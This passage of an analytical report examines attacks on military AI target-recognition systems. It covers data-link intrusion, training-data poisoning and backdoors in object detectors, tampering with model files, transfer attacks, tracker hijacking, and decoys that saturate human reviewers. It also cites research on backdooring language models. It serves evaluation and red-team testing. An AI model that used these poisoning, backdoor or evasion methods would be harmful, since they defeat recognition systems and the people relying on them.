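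Zhang and colleagues note that missed targets are hard for Blue to discover, which would keep p low. But using the access can also exhaust its value. Watson's *Russland-Drohnen* reports that the surveillance of Russian operators lost its intelligence value partly because Ukrainian forces had struck Russian command posts and launch sites.

Other intruders have chosen to destroy or disrupt. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian hackers say they compromised a major Russian drone company*, the attackers claim to have collected information about the company's drones and then destroyed 47 terabytes of data. The company denies that the attack succeeded. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* describes a break-in that stopped the distribution of drone software, though the developers say the software itself was unharmed. These cases give the third premise some support,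 but both involved company networks, where the intruders may have had no live video to alter.

Leaving out digital attacks also affects RAND's advice to combine sensors. Zhang and colleagues say that Red would struggle to fool three types of sensor at once "without a digital injection method". An intruder at the point where the sensor feeds are combined might be able to alter all three.

### Ordinary cyberattacks and the assumption of access

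Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, take a position close to RAND's second premise. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, they write that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than computed adversarial attacks, "assuming cyber access". An attacker with that access can slow the system down or flood it with false detections without calculating how the model responds to each pixel.

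The paper is a survey and does not measure the two kinds of attack against each other. It cites a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim. It also cites the RAND study, among others, for the point that academic attacks may fail in practice, so its support for RAND is not fully independent.

The condition about access matters a great deal. An attack's overall chance of success is:

P(success) = P(access) × P(effect, given access)

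In a hypothetical case, malicious software would work 95% of the time once installed, but the attacker has only a 5% chance of installing it, so the attack has just under a 5% chance of success. A crew painting its own truck is certain to have access, so if the paint works 20% of the time, the crew is about four times as likely to succeed. For an intelligence service that has already broken into the system, the software is the better option because its chance of success rises to 95%.

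The National Academies committee considers cyber access the most likely source of risk to AI systems, but finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems. Both can be true if intruders sometimes get into a system but rarely gain full access to the model. The committee proposes red-team research on two scenarios, one in which the attacker tries to breach the network and another in which the attacker relies on camouflage and concealment.

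### What a deciding test would measure

To settle the dispute over small digital changes, a tester could give several red teams the same limited access to a video feed and let them choose whether to block it, replay earlier footage, alter the images crudely or add faint noise. The tester would record how many targets the system missed and how long the defenders took to notice the attack. In a second trial, the teams would have to gain access themselves, which would show how often attackers can get the access that the first trial assumes.

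SABER, the US military's red-team programme, plans to test some attacks on data links. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), its teams must both gain access and affect the AI. They may attack communication pathways to gain access, but DARPA is not interested in cyberattacks on command-and-control nodes. The exercises will vary how much the attackers know and how stealthy the attacks are.

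For planning purposes, DARPA assumes that each exercise lasts seven days. That is long enough to compare immediate effects, but a manipulation with a 2% daily chance of discovery would go undetected for the whole week about 87% of the time. The exercise could show that the defenders had missed it so far, but not whether it could last for months. Records of real intrusions cover longer periods but omit any manipulation that nobody has discovered.

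## Training data, model files and knowledge of the system

An attacker who alters the training data or the stored model can finish months before take-off, whereas an intruder on a drone's data link has to act during the flight. Preventing an attacker from copying the data or model requires different protection, because a write-protected weights file can still be copied.

### How poisoned data changes a model

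Developers train a recognition model on examples, each consisting of an image x and a label y. For an object detector, the label gives a box and a class for every object in the image. The training software adjusts the model's weights w to solve roughly this problem:

minimise over w: the sum of Loss(w, x, y) over all examples

The training software treats every example as genuine. If an attacker has added altered examples, the software includes their losses in the same sum, so the final weights are a compromise between fitting the developers' examples and fitting the attacker's.

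In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes labels, for instance by labeling a tank as a truck. In a clean-label attack, he alters the images but leaves the correct labels in place. A clean-label attack is harder to do well, but it requires access only to the raw images, and someone who checks the labels will find nothing wrong.

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a dirty-label attack on images of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small coloured patch into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels to "military truck". They then added the patch to every test image and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a military truck. The table gives the results for one detector, YOLOv10, over nine patch sizes. The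 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is for images without the patch.

| Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack's highest success rate against an older detector, YOLOv3, was 52%, also with 40% of the images poisoned. At that level the models were so inaccurate that their developers would probably have noticed. The detectors also mistook clean images for military trucks about as often as images with the patch, and sometimes more often. The wrong labels therefore probably caused most of the errors, and the patch had little effect.

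The results may not hold for drones, because most of the images show vehicles seen from the ground and the dataset is small. Still, the results make this attack look impractical for anyone who cannot alter a large part of the training set unnoticed.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Other research makes poisoning look much easier. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents could put a backdoor into language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If image models behaved the same way, a defender could not dilute the poison by collecting more data.

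But those were text models, and their backdoor only had to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A detector has to find an object as well as name it. In the TNO experiment, 20% of the whole dataset would be about 290 images, and poisoning at that rate achieved at most 10% success. The two experiments differ in too many ways for their results to show whether the share or the number of poisoned training examples matters for military detectors.

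According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is about 40,000 images. Such collections often consist of web links, so someone who gains control of a linked page can change the picture after the collectors have checked it.

Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps University, compared poisoning with changing the input to a finished model. He used simulated two-dimensional points and a classifier that separates two groups with a straight line. To change the classifier's answer for a chosen point, he could either move that point across the line or alter one training point so that the line moved. Over 10,000 trials, the change to the training point was on average 165 times larger, presumably because the other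 training points also affected the line's position.

An attacker may find it much easier to replace a whole photograph on a web page he controls than to make a small change to the live video from a drone. A perturbation budget measures only the size of the change, so by that standard poisoning would seem the weaker attack.

### Backdoors with physical triggers

To create a backdoor by poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and pairs it with the behaviour he wants. Training then tends to produce a model that answers correctly on ordinary images but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. The model can pass an accuracy test because the test images do not contain the trigger. To use the backdoor, someone has to put the trigger in the sensor's view.

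A real trigger rarely looks the same from one image to the next. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained image detectors with a small square trigger that was always in the top-left corner. When they moved the trigger to 144 positions across the test images, the backdoor worked only about 4% of the time on average. A larger trigger, 50 by 50 pixels, worked up to 87% of the time when its size and position matched the training images, but less often when it was bigger or smaller than in training.

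Liu and colleagues photographed an ordinary mug from several angles and inserted it into training images at various sizes and positions. They report that the average success rate over all positions was 70.81% better than with the usual method. Success across positions would matter for a truck, since its crew cannot choose where in the frame it appears.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) compared several backdoors meant to make a detector miss any object with a trigger. They trained three image detectors on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs.

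| Attack | What the attacker changes | Objects with the trigger that vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Align, trigger of fixed size | Images only | 32–38% |
| Align, triggers of random sizes | Images only | 55–80% |
| UBA | Images and labels | 29–98% |
| BadDet+ | Images and the training procedure | 97–98% |

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning the data alone is unreliable, because the older attacks still failed in some cases even with a much higher share of poisoned images. Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the loss whenever the model confidently recognises an object that carries the trigger. The attacker must therefore control the training, which counts as control of the model. The researchers consider this realistic because many developers either pay outside companies to train models or start from weights that someone else has published.

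BadDet+ lowered one detector's mean average precision on ordinary images from 50.4% to 44.4%. The other two detectors lost only about one point. A developer with an untampered version for comparison might notice the larger drop, but one who had bought the model from a contractor would have no such version.

Tests of backdoors that make a detector report the wrong class for an object should also measure how often it still reports the correct one. An older attack, BadDet, made detectors report the attacker's chosen class for 99% of the objects with the trigger. But for 45% to 76% of those objects, the detectors still reported the correct class in a second box. A human reviewer who received both boxes would have reason to look more closely.

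*CIS-BA* (2025) describes a backdoor triggered by the relationship between ordinary objects rather than by a single object, with reported success rates above 95% on COCO and real-world video. Such a trigger could be hard for a data inspector to find. Liezenga and colleagues' inspection tool, for example, looks for patches that stand out from the rest of an image. Given one clean and one poisoned image of a military vehicle, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94% of the time, but it barely detected the smallest patches. An arrangement of ordinary objects would probably stand out even less.

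A backdoor also lets the attacker use a large, plain object as the trigger in the field, because the training creates the weakness. An adversarial patch depends on a computed pattern whose detail blurs with distance. The trigger still has to fill enough pixels for the model to respond to it.

### Tampering with a finished model

After training, the weights sit in a file that people store, copy, compress and load onto drones. An attacker who can write to this file can edit the weights or replace the whole model without altering any training data, so inspecting that data will not reveal the attack.

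Smith and Ingram identify public model libraries as one way an attacker could reach a perception system. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and others were still being found a year later. These files could run hidden code when loaded, which is relevant to this report only if the code interferes with recognition.

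An attacker can also plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model is compressed. To run a model on a small computer, developers often round its weights, for example from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers. Smith and Ingram cite research, including work on object detectors, in which the rounding itself set off the hidden behaviour. A tester who examined only the full-size model would see nothing wrong, so the test has to cover the compressed version that will be used in flight.

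Smith and Ingram recommend checksums and digital signatures. A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file is edited. A signature also shows who vouched for the file. Both protect against tampering after the file is signed, but not against a backdoor introduced during training. Legitimate compression also changes the file, so the developers have to sign it again.

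### An enemy who poses for the camera

If an army retrains its model on footage from its own drones, an enemy who knows this can poison the training set by altering what the drones film, even if the enemy controls only the target or the scene.

Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an enemy might attach patches to vehicles or buildings he expects the defender to film, but they did not test this. In their experiment the attacker inserted the patches digitally and also changed the labels, which an enemy in front of the camera cannot do directly.

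Poisoning the training data can easily backfire if the attacker doesn't control the labels. If the attacker paints a pattern on his trucks and human annotators label them as trucks, retraining will help the model recognise trucks with that pattern. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about decoys, which could give the defender examples to train on.

The attacker benefits only if the correct label already suits him. The Align attack therefore places triggers in the background, where annotators correctly mark no object, and the model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. The success rates in the table suggest that this can work without false labels, at least when the attacker inserts the triggers digitally.

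Automatic labelling would give the enemy more influence. If the developers let the current model label new footage, a camouflaged truck that the model misses enters the training set labelled as empty road. The enemy has then caused a false label without access to the labels.

The enemy would still have trouble poisoning a large share of the data. If the drones capture 200 images of altered scenes and the developers keep 20 of them in a training set of 10,000, the enemy has poisoned 0.2% of the set, a hundredth of the lowest share in the TNO experiment.

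DARPA's SABER programme counts poisoning through the environment among its entry points. A bidder for the programme raised the same problem, asking whether the defending team would definitely retrain on data or scenes that the attackers had poisoned. DARPA replied that this would be part of the experiments, with "no guarantees necessarily", but that it would test poisoned data pipelines.

The exercise is more realistic without that guarantee. A real enemy depends on his opponent to film the altered scene, keep the footage, select it for training, and deploy the new model in time. If each step had a 50% chance of happening, all four would happen only about 6% of the time. An exercise that guaranteed these steps would measure the effect of poisoned data once it was in the training set, but would give little evidence of how often an enemy could get it there.

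The disadvantage is that a failed attack becomes harder to interpret, because the poisoned images may not have affected the model or the defenders may never have trained on them. Testers could distinguish the two cases by recording which poisoned images entered the training set and by running a separate trial in which the defenders have to use them.

### RAND's experiment on knowledge

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing a model he cannot change. They trained a small network, standing in for Blue's model, on CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 pixel pictures show ten kinds of object. It classified 73% of test pictures correctly. Red then attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which alters a picture in a single step:

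x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss at x)

For each number in the picture, the slope shows whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss. Red moves every number by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Red needs Blue's weights to calculate the exact slope. Red did not have them, so it trained a substitute model, attacked that, and gave the resulting pictures to Blue's model.

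| What Red knew | Blue's accuracy under attack | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

Red caused 55 of the 65 points of loss, or about 85%, even with no inside knowledge. If military systems behaved like this, keeping a model secret would give it little protection.

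The experiment probably understates how much knowledge helps an attacker, though. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so every version of the attack left Blue's model close to guessing. A weaker attack might have separated the five levels more clearly. Zhang and colleagues also don't report a trial with random noise of the same strength, so some of the 55 points may come from degrading the image in a way that requires no model.

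Red's ignorance was also fairly mild. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red could train a substitute very similar to Blue's model. When they heavily blurred Red's training pictures, to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy under attack was 20% instead of 18%. Red's wrong guess about the architecture was a network of the same general type with 32 hidden layers instead of 64. (A note in the study describes Blue's model as a three-layer network, so these figures may refer to something other than layers.)

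### Why attacks transfer between models

An attack transfers when it was computed on one model and also works on another. Strom's literature review includes a hypothesis by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit accidental correlations in the training data. Two models trained on similar pictures could learn the same correlations, and an attack that exploits them would then work on both.

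The formula for the one-step attack shows why the models do not have to agree closely. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the slopes of Red's and Blue's models have the same sign for 60% of these numbers, and that every number matters equally. Red then pushes 60% of the numbers in the harmful direction and 40% in the helpful one, so the net effect is 20% of what full knowledge would achieve. Over thousands of numbers, that may still be enough to change the answer Blue's model gives.

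A truck's crew has a much smaller margin because they can change only the pixels that show the truck, and printing and distance remove some of the effect. If a white-box pattern barely works under those conditions, a substitute with a fifth of its effect will probably fail. But even full knowledge of the system does not help if the camera cannot resolve the pattern. In RAND's Jeep trial, the team knew all three models completely, but the printed patches stopped working above roughly 100 feet.

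So moving from digital to physical tests could make knowledge of the system either more or less valuable. The simulated drone tests by Shrestha and colleagues give some support to both possibilities, since a computed pattern worked only slightly better than an ordinary design against object detectors but much better against one segmentation model.

Newer work confirms that patches can transfer, but doesn't establish how much effectiveness they lose. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) computed patches on two detectors at once, and the patches substantially reduced performance on other detectors and datasets. The paper also describes the patches as effective after printing, but its discussion of the physical tests gives no success rates. In the radar simulations of *SAIPAS*, transfer varied widely between pairs of models.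 A crew with only a substitute model would therefore struggle to predict whether its pattern will work.

### What a captured drone reveals

An army can learn about an opponent's model by recovering the machine that runs it. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone used on the Sumy front that can search for and select targets with AI. According to Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025), its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The Defense Post's *Russian Kamikaze Drone Uses NVIDIA, Intel, Sony Electronics* shows the module retrieved from the drone and identifies a Sony image sensor.

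The V2U is one of several such cases. In *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, Litnarovych reports a Ukrainian technical analysis of a Geran-2 attack drone with AI. Kyiv Post describes published 3D models and parts lists for two more Russian drones, the Lancet and the Scalpel. Operators still guide both, but Ukrainian intelligence says Russia is trying to add AI modules to the Lancet.

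These reports describe hardware, and none mentions Ukraine recovering a model's weights. A parts list can still help an attacker estimate how much detail the camera can record, based on the type of image sensor, and how large the model can be, based on the computer's power.

The drone's memory may hold more. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* explains that the V2U's computer can run AI models on board and compare the camera's view with images loaded before the flight. A drone that recognises targets without a radio link has to carry its recognition model, unlike one that only sends video to a ground station. On-board processing therefore exposes the model to capture, although it protects video from an intruder on the link.

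A crash may destroy the memory, and encryption may keep its contents unreadable. But if the computer still works, engineers could show it images and record its outputs without reading the weights. They could query the model as a black box as often as they liked, and so learn far more than a truck's crew does from a drone overhead. Smith and Ingram note that attackers can use such queries to build a close copy of a model.

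A captured model may also be out of date. RAND's second-best attacker gives a rough idea of how useful an old version would be, because Red's substitute had the same training data and architecture as Blue's model but different weights. Attacks using the substitute lowered the performance of Blue's model by 63 points, only two fewer than attacks using the exact weights. A new version trained on very different data, or with a different architecture, would probably differ more from the captured one.

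Public sources can fill some gaps in an enemy's knowledge of the system. Liezenga and colleagues observe that military developers are starting to adopt the open datasets and ready-made models that civilian developers use, because building everything themselves takes too long or is impossible. An enemy can download the same files, and he doesn't need to know exactly which ones the developers chose, since he can compute a pattern on several likely models together.

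### Full knowledge or graded knowledge

Strom assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model. He considers this reasonable because many companies publish their methods in enough detail for an attacker to identify the algorithm, and the intended use suggests what data they trained on. But an attacker who knows this much could still lack the weights and the actual data. In Strom's simulations, an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the training data was at a considerable disadvantage to one who had the data itself.

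The risk of capture is a better reason to assume that an attacker has full knowledge of the system. An attacker who recovers a drone intact can turn its model from hidden-box to white-box within hours, and the drone's owner may not find out. Cryptographers similarly design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because a key is much easier to replace than a model. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that treats models rather like keys. Blue splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part, deploys one, and replaces it if Red steals the weights. This defence made Blue more vulnerable to a Red with no inside knowledge. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under such an attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

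Always assuming that the attacker has full knowledge can therefore lead to bad decisions, and it can also make a test uninformative. If every candidate model fails against an attacker who has its weights, the results do not help an army choose between them or decide how much to spend on secrecy. Zhang and colleagues advise Blue to protect its model parameters and training data, but add that knowing the details gave Red only a minor advantage, so Blue should weigh the cost of protection against the benefit. To weigh these, an army needs to test its own models at several levels of attacker knowledge.

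DARPA plans to grade access this way in SABER, with white-box, black-box and hidden-box attackers and an intermediate gray-box level. For a drone that carries its model over enemy territory, it is right to assume the attacker has full knowledge when deciding whether the system is safe to rely on for months. For a model that stays in a guarded ground station, a lower level may be more realistic, as long as the army repeats the test after any theft or leak.

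The levels would be more useful if they matched things an enemy could obtain. One red team could receive only the drone's parts list, another a working computer with encrypted memory, and a third the weights of the previous version. Each team would then paint the same truck to evade detection, and the difference in missed detections would show how much each item helps the enemy.

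## What the attacker wants: evasion, misidentification, saturation

The crew of a truck under a drone may want the drone's model to miss the truck (evasion) or label it a bus (misidentification). They may also want the reviewer to receive so many other alerts that nobody checks the one for their truck (saturation). Each goal requires a different error from the system, so a defence against one may do nothing against the others.

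### The error each goal needs

Evasion succeeds when the system fails to detect a target that is in view. Misidentification succeeds when the system puts a bounding box in the right place but gives it the wrong label. Saturation succeeds when there are more detections than the system, its operators or its weapons can handle.

A dummy launcher meant to attract a missile has to keep looking like a launcher until somebody fires, but a false alarm meant to saturate reviewers only has to take up their time, which it does even if they reject it after two minutes.

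An attacker can also succeed by slowing the software down, even if all its answers are correct. If a model correctly finds a truck but takes four seconds per frame, a weapon that needs the truck's current position may miss.

Zhang and colleagues give Red two options, which it can combine. Stealth forces missed detections, and deception uses decoys to force false ones. They left deception for later work because of their sponsor's preference and limited time and resources. Misidentification fits both options, since a tank labelled as a bus is both a missed tank and a false bus.

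### Hiding the real and showing the false

Military writers divided deception in a similar way long before recognition software existed. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) distinguishes dissimulation, which hides information, from simulation, which presents false information. According to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, the deception expert Barton Whaley described six methods in a 1982 paper. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989), an article on planning deception, uses the same six. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since Whaley wrote about deceiving people.

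| Method | How it works | Nearest goal against a recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the real thing by making it hard to notice | Evasion |
| Repackaging | Hides the real thing by making it look like something else | Misidentification |
| Dazzling | Hides the real thing by confusing the observer | Saturation, or evasion by blinding a sensor |
| Mimicking | Shows a false thing that imitates a real one | One false object |
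| Inventing | Shows a false thing with no real original, such as a fictitious unit | One or more false objects |
| Decoying | Shows a false thing to draw attention away | One false object, or saturation |

The match is loose because many deceptions hide and show at once. Disguising a launcher as a bus, for example, hides the launcher and shows a bus. In the Naval Institute's article, the planner does both on purpose, first altering the pattern of the real operation and then building a credible pattern for a false one. A crew could do the same by covering its launcher and leaving a dummy in the next field.

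Whaley's scheme also assumes that deception exploits errors of the human mind, but a model makes different errors. A printed pattern that masks a truck from a detector may be the most conspicuous object in the picture to a person, and so draw attention to the truck. An attack that slows the software has no obvious place in the scheme, because it does not require anyone to believe anything false.

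### Which access serves which goal

Most of the access classes can serve more than one goal, but some combinations are much easier than others.

| Access class | Evasion | Misidentification | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Paint, a patch or a cover | Paint and panels that imitate another vehicle | Poor fit: one object seldom causes many alerts |
| Scene | Smoke, or a net on poles | A pattern projected onto the target | Decoys in large numbers |
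| Sensor channel | Blinding a camera | Possible, but needs a precise signal | False radar or lidar echoes |
| Data link | Deleting a box or replaying old video | Changing the class in a report | Inserting false reports |
| Training data or model | A backdoor that makes objects vanish | A backdoor that changes the class | A backdoor that adds boxes |

An intruder on the data link has the widest choice of goals, since he can delete, relabel or add a detection with about the same effort. The truck's crew has the narrowest choice. To achieve saturation, they need to control the scene, and usually a large part of it.

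Studies of self-driving cars are a poor guide to saturation. The review by Khan and colleagues sorts attack goals into misclassified objects, detection and tracking errors, and missed lane markings, with no category for too many detections. That makes sense for a car, which has no human reviewers to overwhelm and may brake for a single false obstacle. But too many alerts can overwhelm an army that relies on people to check them, and these studies were not designed to find that weakness.

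### A missed frame and a lost track

Evasion in one frame of video is worth little if the system finds the truck in the next. RAND's figure of one correct detection every 3.3 seconds is a case of a general formula. If an attack succeeds in a share p of frames and the camera records f frames a second, the average time between correct detections is:

gap = 1 / (f × (1 − p))

RAND set p at 99% and f at 30 frames a second, and assumed in a note that errors are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. The frame rate matters because a system that examines only five frames a second would go 20 seconds on average between errors.

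Whether one detection every 3.3 seconds is enough for a track, as Zhang and colleagues think, depends on the tracker, the software that links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe a common design for self-driving cars. The tracker predicts where each known object will be in the next frame and looks for a detection near that position. Two thresholds keep it from reacting to every error:

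- It opens a track only after detecting an object in several frames in a row, usually a fifth of a second's worth, or 6 frames at 30 frames a second.
- It deletes a track only after failing to find the object for a longer period, usually two seconds, or 60 frames.

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack on the detector alone has to succeed in over 98% of frames to erase an object from this tracker's output, and they knew of no attack with that success rate.

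Their result seems to support RAND, but the thresholds also count against RAND's argument. The deletion limit of 60 frames is shorter than RAND's average gap of 100. If misses are independent across frames, the chance that the detector misses the truck in all of the next 60 frames is 0.99 to the power of 60, or 55%. So after any given detection, this tracker would more often than not drop the truck before the next one.

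The 98% requirement also suits a car, which meets a stop sign for a few seconds, better than a drone, which may watch a road for an hour. The longer the drone watches, the more chances there are for 60 misses in a row. Under the same assumption of independent frames, the average wait for such a run is:

| Share of frames in which the attack succeeds | Average time until 60 misses in a row |
|---|---|
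| 90% | About 3 minutes |
| 98% | 3.9 seconds |
| 99% | 2.8 seconds |

Once this tracker had lost the truck, it would hardly ever find it again. If the attack succeeded 90% of the time, the tracker would take about ten hours to get six detections in a row, and at 99% it would take far longer.

A sensible designer would change those settings for surveillance. A truck at 15 metres per second covers about 50 metres in 3.3 seconds. On an empty road, a tracker that waits that long between detections could safely treat two sightings 50 metres apart as the same truck. On a busy road, it might link the truck to the wrong vehicle. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps its own model of the objects in an area, similar to a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several possible links until later detections show which is correct. RAND's claim is plausible for that kind of software but wrong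 for the car tracker.

### When misses come in runs

The assumption that errors are uncorrelated is harder to accept, because neighbouring frames are so alike that detections and misses both tend to come in runs. How long the truck stays hidden then depends on how long these runs last.

If the model still finds the truck in 1% of frames, but the detections come in runs averaging L frames, the hidden stretches between runs average 99 × L frames.

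| Average run of detections | Average hidden stretch | Distance covered at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (roughly RAND's case) | 3.3 seconds | 50 metres |
| 10 frames | 33 seconds | 495 metres |
| 30 frames | 99 seconds | About 1.5 kilometres |

All three attacks have the same 99% success rate. With independent frames, the system gets about 18 scattered detections a minute. In the last row, it gets one clear second of the truck about every hundred seconds, and in between the truck can turn off the road.

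Longer gaps do not always favour the attacker, though. A tracker that needs six detections in a row would ignore all 18 scattered detections, but it would open a track during a run of 30. In RAND's scenario, where people review positive detections, a single frame might be enough to alert someone, so the attacker gains from clustered misses. If the system reports only established tracks, the attacker may do better with frequent but isolated misses. The share of missed frames alone does not show this difference, so testers could also publish the lengths of the hidden stretches and the number of tracks the system opened.

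An attacker can also target the tracker directly. In what Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, a patch erases the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways. When the real box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. On 20 video clips recorded from cars, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it affected three consecutive frames, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

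With the usual thresholds, the tracker loses the real object for a fifth of a second and keeps the false track for two seconds. That could make a car brake or crash, but a reviewer watching a road by drone would barely notice it.

Losing the link between sightings matters more if a person has already confirmed the truck as a target and the system is supposed to keep following it. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) counts an attack as successful when the system stops linking a pedestrian to their earlier track, even if it still detects them. A switch between two overlapping vehicles could leave the operator following the wrong one, with no missed detection to alert him.

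### Which wrong label helps the attacker

A wrong label helps an attacker only if the system or its operators treat the two classes differently. If 100 tanks pass under a drone, one pattern might make the model label 40 of them as military trucks, while another might make it label 15 as civilian trucks. The first pattern is the better attack when judged by accuracy, because it leaves 60% of the labels correct and the second leaves 85%.

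If the system sends an alert for every military vehicle, the first pattern hides no tanks. All 100 reach the reviewer, who may see from the picture that 40 are mislabeled. The second pattern keeps 15 tanks off the reviewer's screen, which for the reviewer is the same as evasion. If the system alerts only on tanks, the first pattern hides 40 and the second still hides 15.

An attacker can benefit from making the system label a tank as a truck, even when every vehicle produces an alert. A commander with few missiles will probably fire them at tanks first, so a mislabelled tank may survive longer. The benefit depends on the reviewer trusting the label, and is largest when the image is hard for people to read, as with radar.

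In most systems, the more useful error for an attacker is mistaking a military vehicle for a civilian one. But feigning civilian status to kill, injure or capture an enemy is perfidy, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits. Ordinary camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses.

The opposite error, a civilian vehicle labelled as military, adds a false alarm. In the TNO poisoning experiment, the attacker tried to make the detector report a military truck whatever was in the image. That label would lower a tank's priority as a target, but on a civilian car it would give the reviewer one more alert to reject. The same backdoor could therefore cause misidentification or add to saturation, depending on which vehicles carried the trigger. A tester needs a table of true classes against reported classes to distinguish these errors, because a single accuracy score counts every wrong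 label alike.

Labels that keep changing can do damage even when no single label is useful to an attacker. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with no attacker involved. Zhang and colleagues describe the official investigation, which found that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. The pedestrian's class changed at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so the software never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a class change. In a system without that correction, an attacker who made a truck's label flicker might achieve the effect of a lost track without hiding the truck.

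### A queue of alerts

The effect of saturation on people follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 30 alerts an hour and normally receives 15. An attacker's decoys add 25, so 40 now arrive. The backlog grows by the difference between the arrival rate a and the clearing rate c:

backlog = (a − c) × hours

waiting time for a new alert = backlog / c

The backlog grows by 10 alerts an hour. After six hours it reaches 60 alerts, and a new alert waits two hours for review. A truck driving at 15 metres per second could be over 100 kilometres away by the time a reviewer opens its picture. An evaluation of the model alone would count this as a success, because the model detected the truck correctly.

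The delay continues after the attack ends. If the decoys stop after six hours, the team reduces the backlog by 15 alerts an hour and needs another four hours to clear it.

An attacker can delay reviews without exceeding the team's capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly. If the team works like a single reviewer and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random, queueing theory gives an average wait of a / (c × (c − a)) hours, where a is the number of alerts arriving per hour and c is the number the team can review per hour. At the normal 15 alerts an hour, the average wait is two minutes. Adding 12 decoys an hour raises it to 18 minutes, and adding 14 raises it to almost an hour, although the team can still keep up in the long run.

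The defenders will react, and several of their options help the attacker. They could raise the model's confidence threshold until only 30 alerts an hour remain. If the discarded alerts were a random quarter of the total, the system would also miss a quarter of the real vehicles, and the attacker would have achieved evasion without altering the vehicles. The defenders could review the newest alerts first, which keeps the wait for those short, but they would never get to some of the older ones. They could also spend 90 seconds on each alert instead of two minutes and accept more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which false alarms force Blue to ignore the AI system.

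A better response is for the system to record the location of each object the reviewers have dismissed, so that a dummy truck that has stood in the same field since morning needs only one review. The attacker then has to supply 25 new false objects every hour, or move the old ones. The risk is that he could replace a dismissed dummy with a real truck.

### Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used false targets or very large numbers of drones. The published figures mostly describe effects on people and weapons.

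In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden replicas of its US-supplied rocket launchers. The replicas could be indistinguishable from the real launchers when seen through Russian drone cameras. The drones passed the replicas' locations to ships in the Black Sea, and a senior Ukrainian official said that the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The newspaper had seen photographs of the replicas, but the missile count comes from an unnamed official whose side benefited from it.

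By the definitions above, this was misidentification rather than saturation, because each replica worked only if the Russians mistook it for a launcher worth a missile, and what they lost was weapons. The ten missiles are not evidence of how recognition software would perform. A model trained on photographs of launchers might misclassify a good wooden copy as readily as a drone operator did, while one that also used a thermal camera might detect that the engine was cold.

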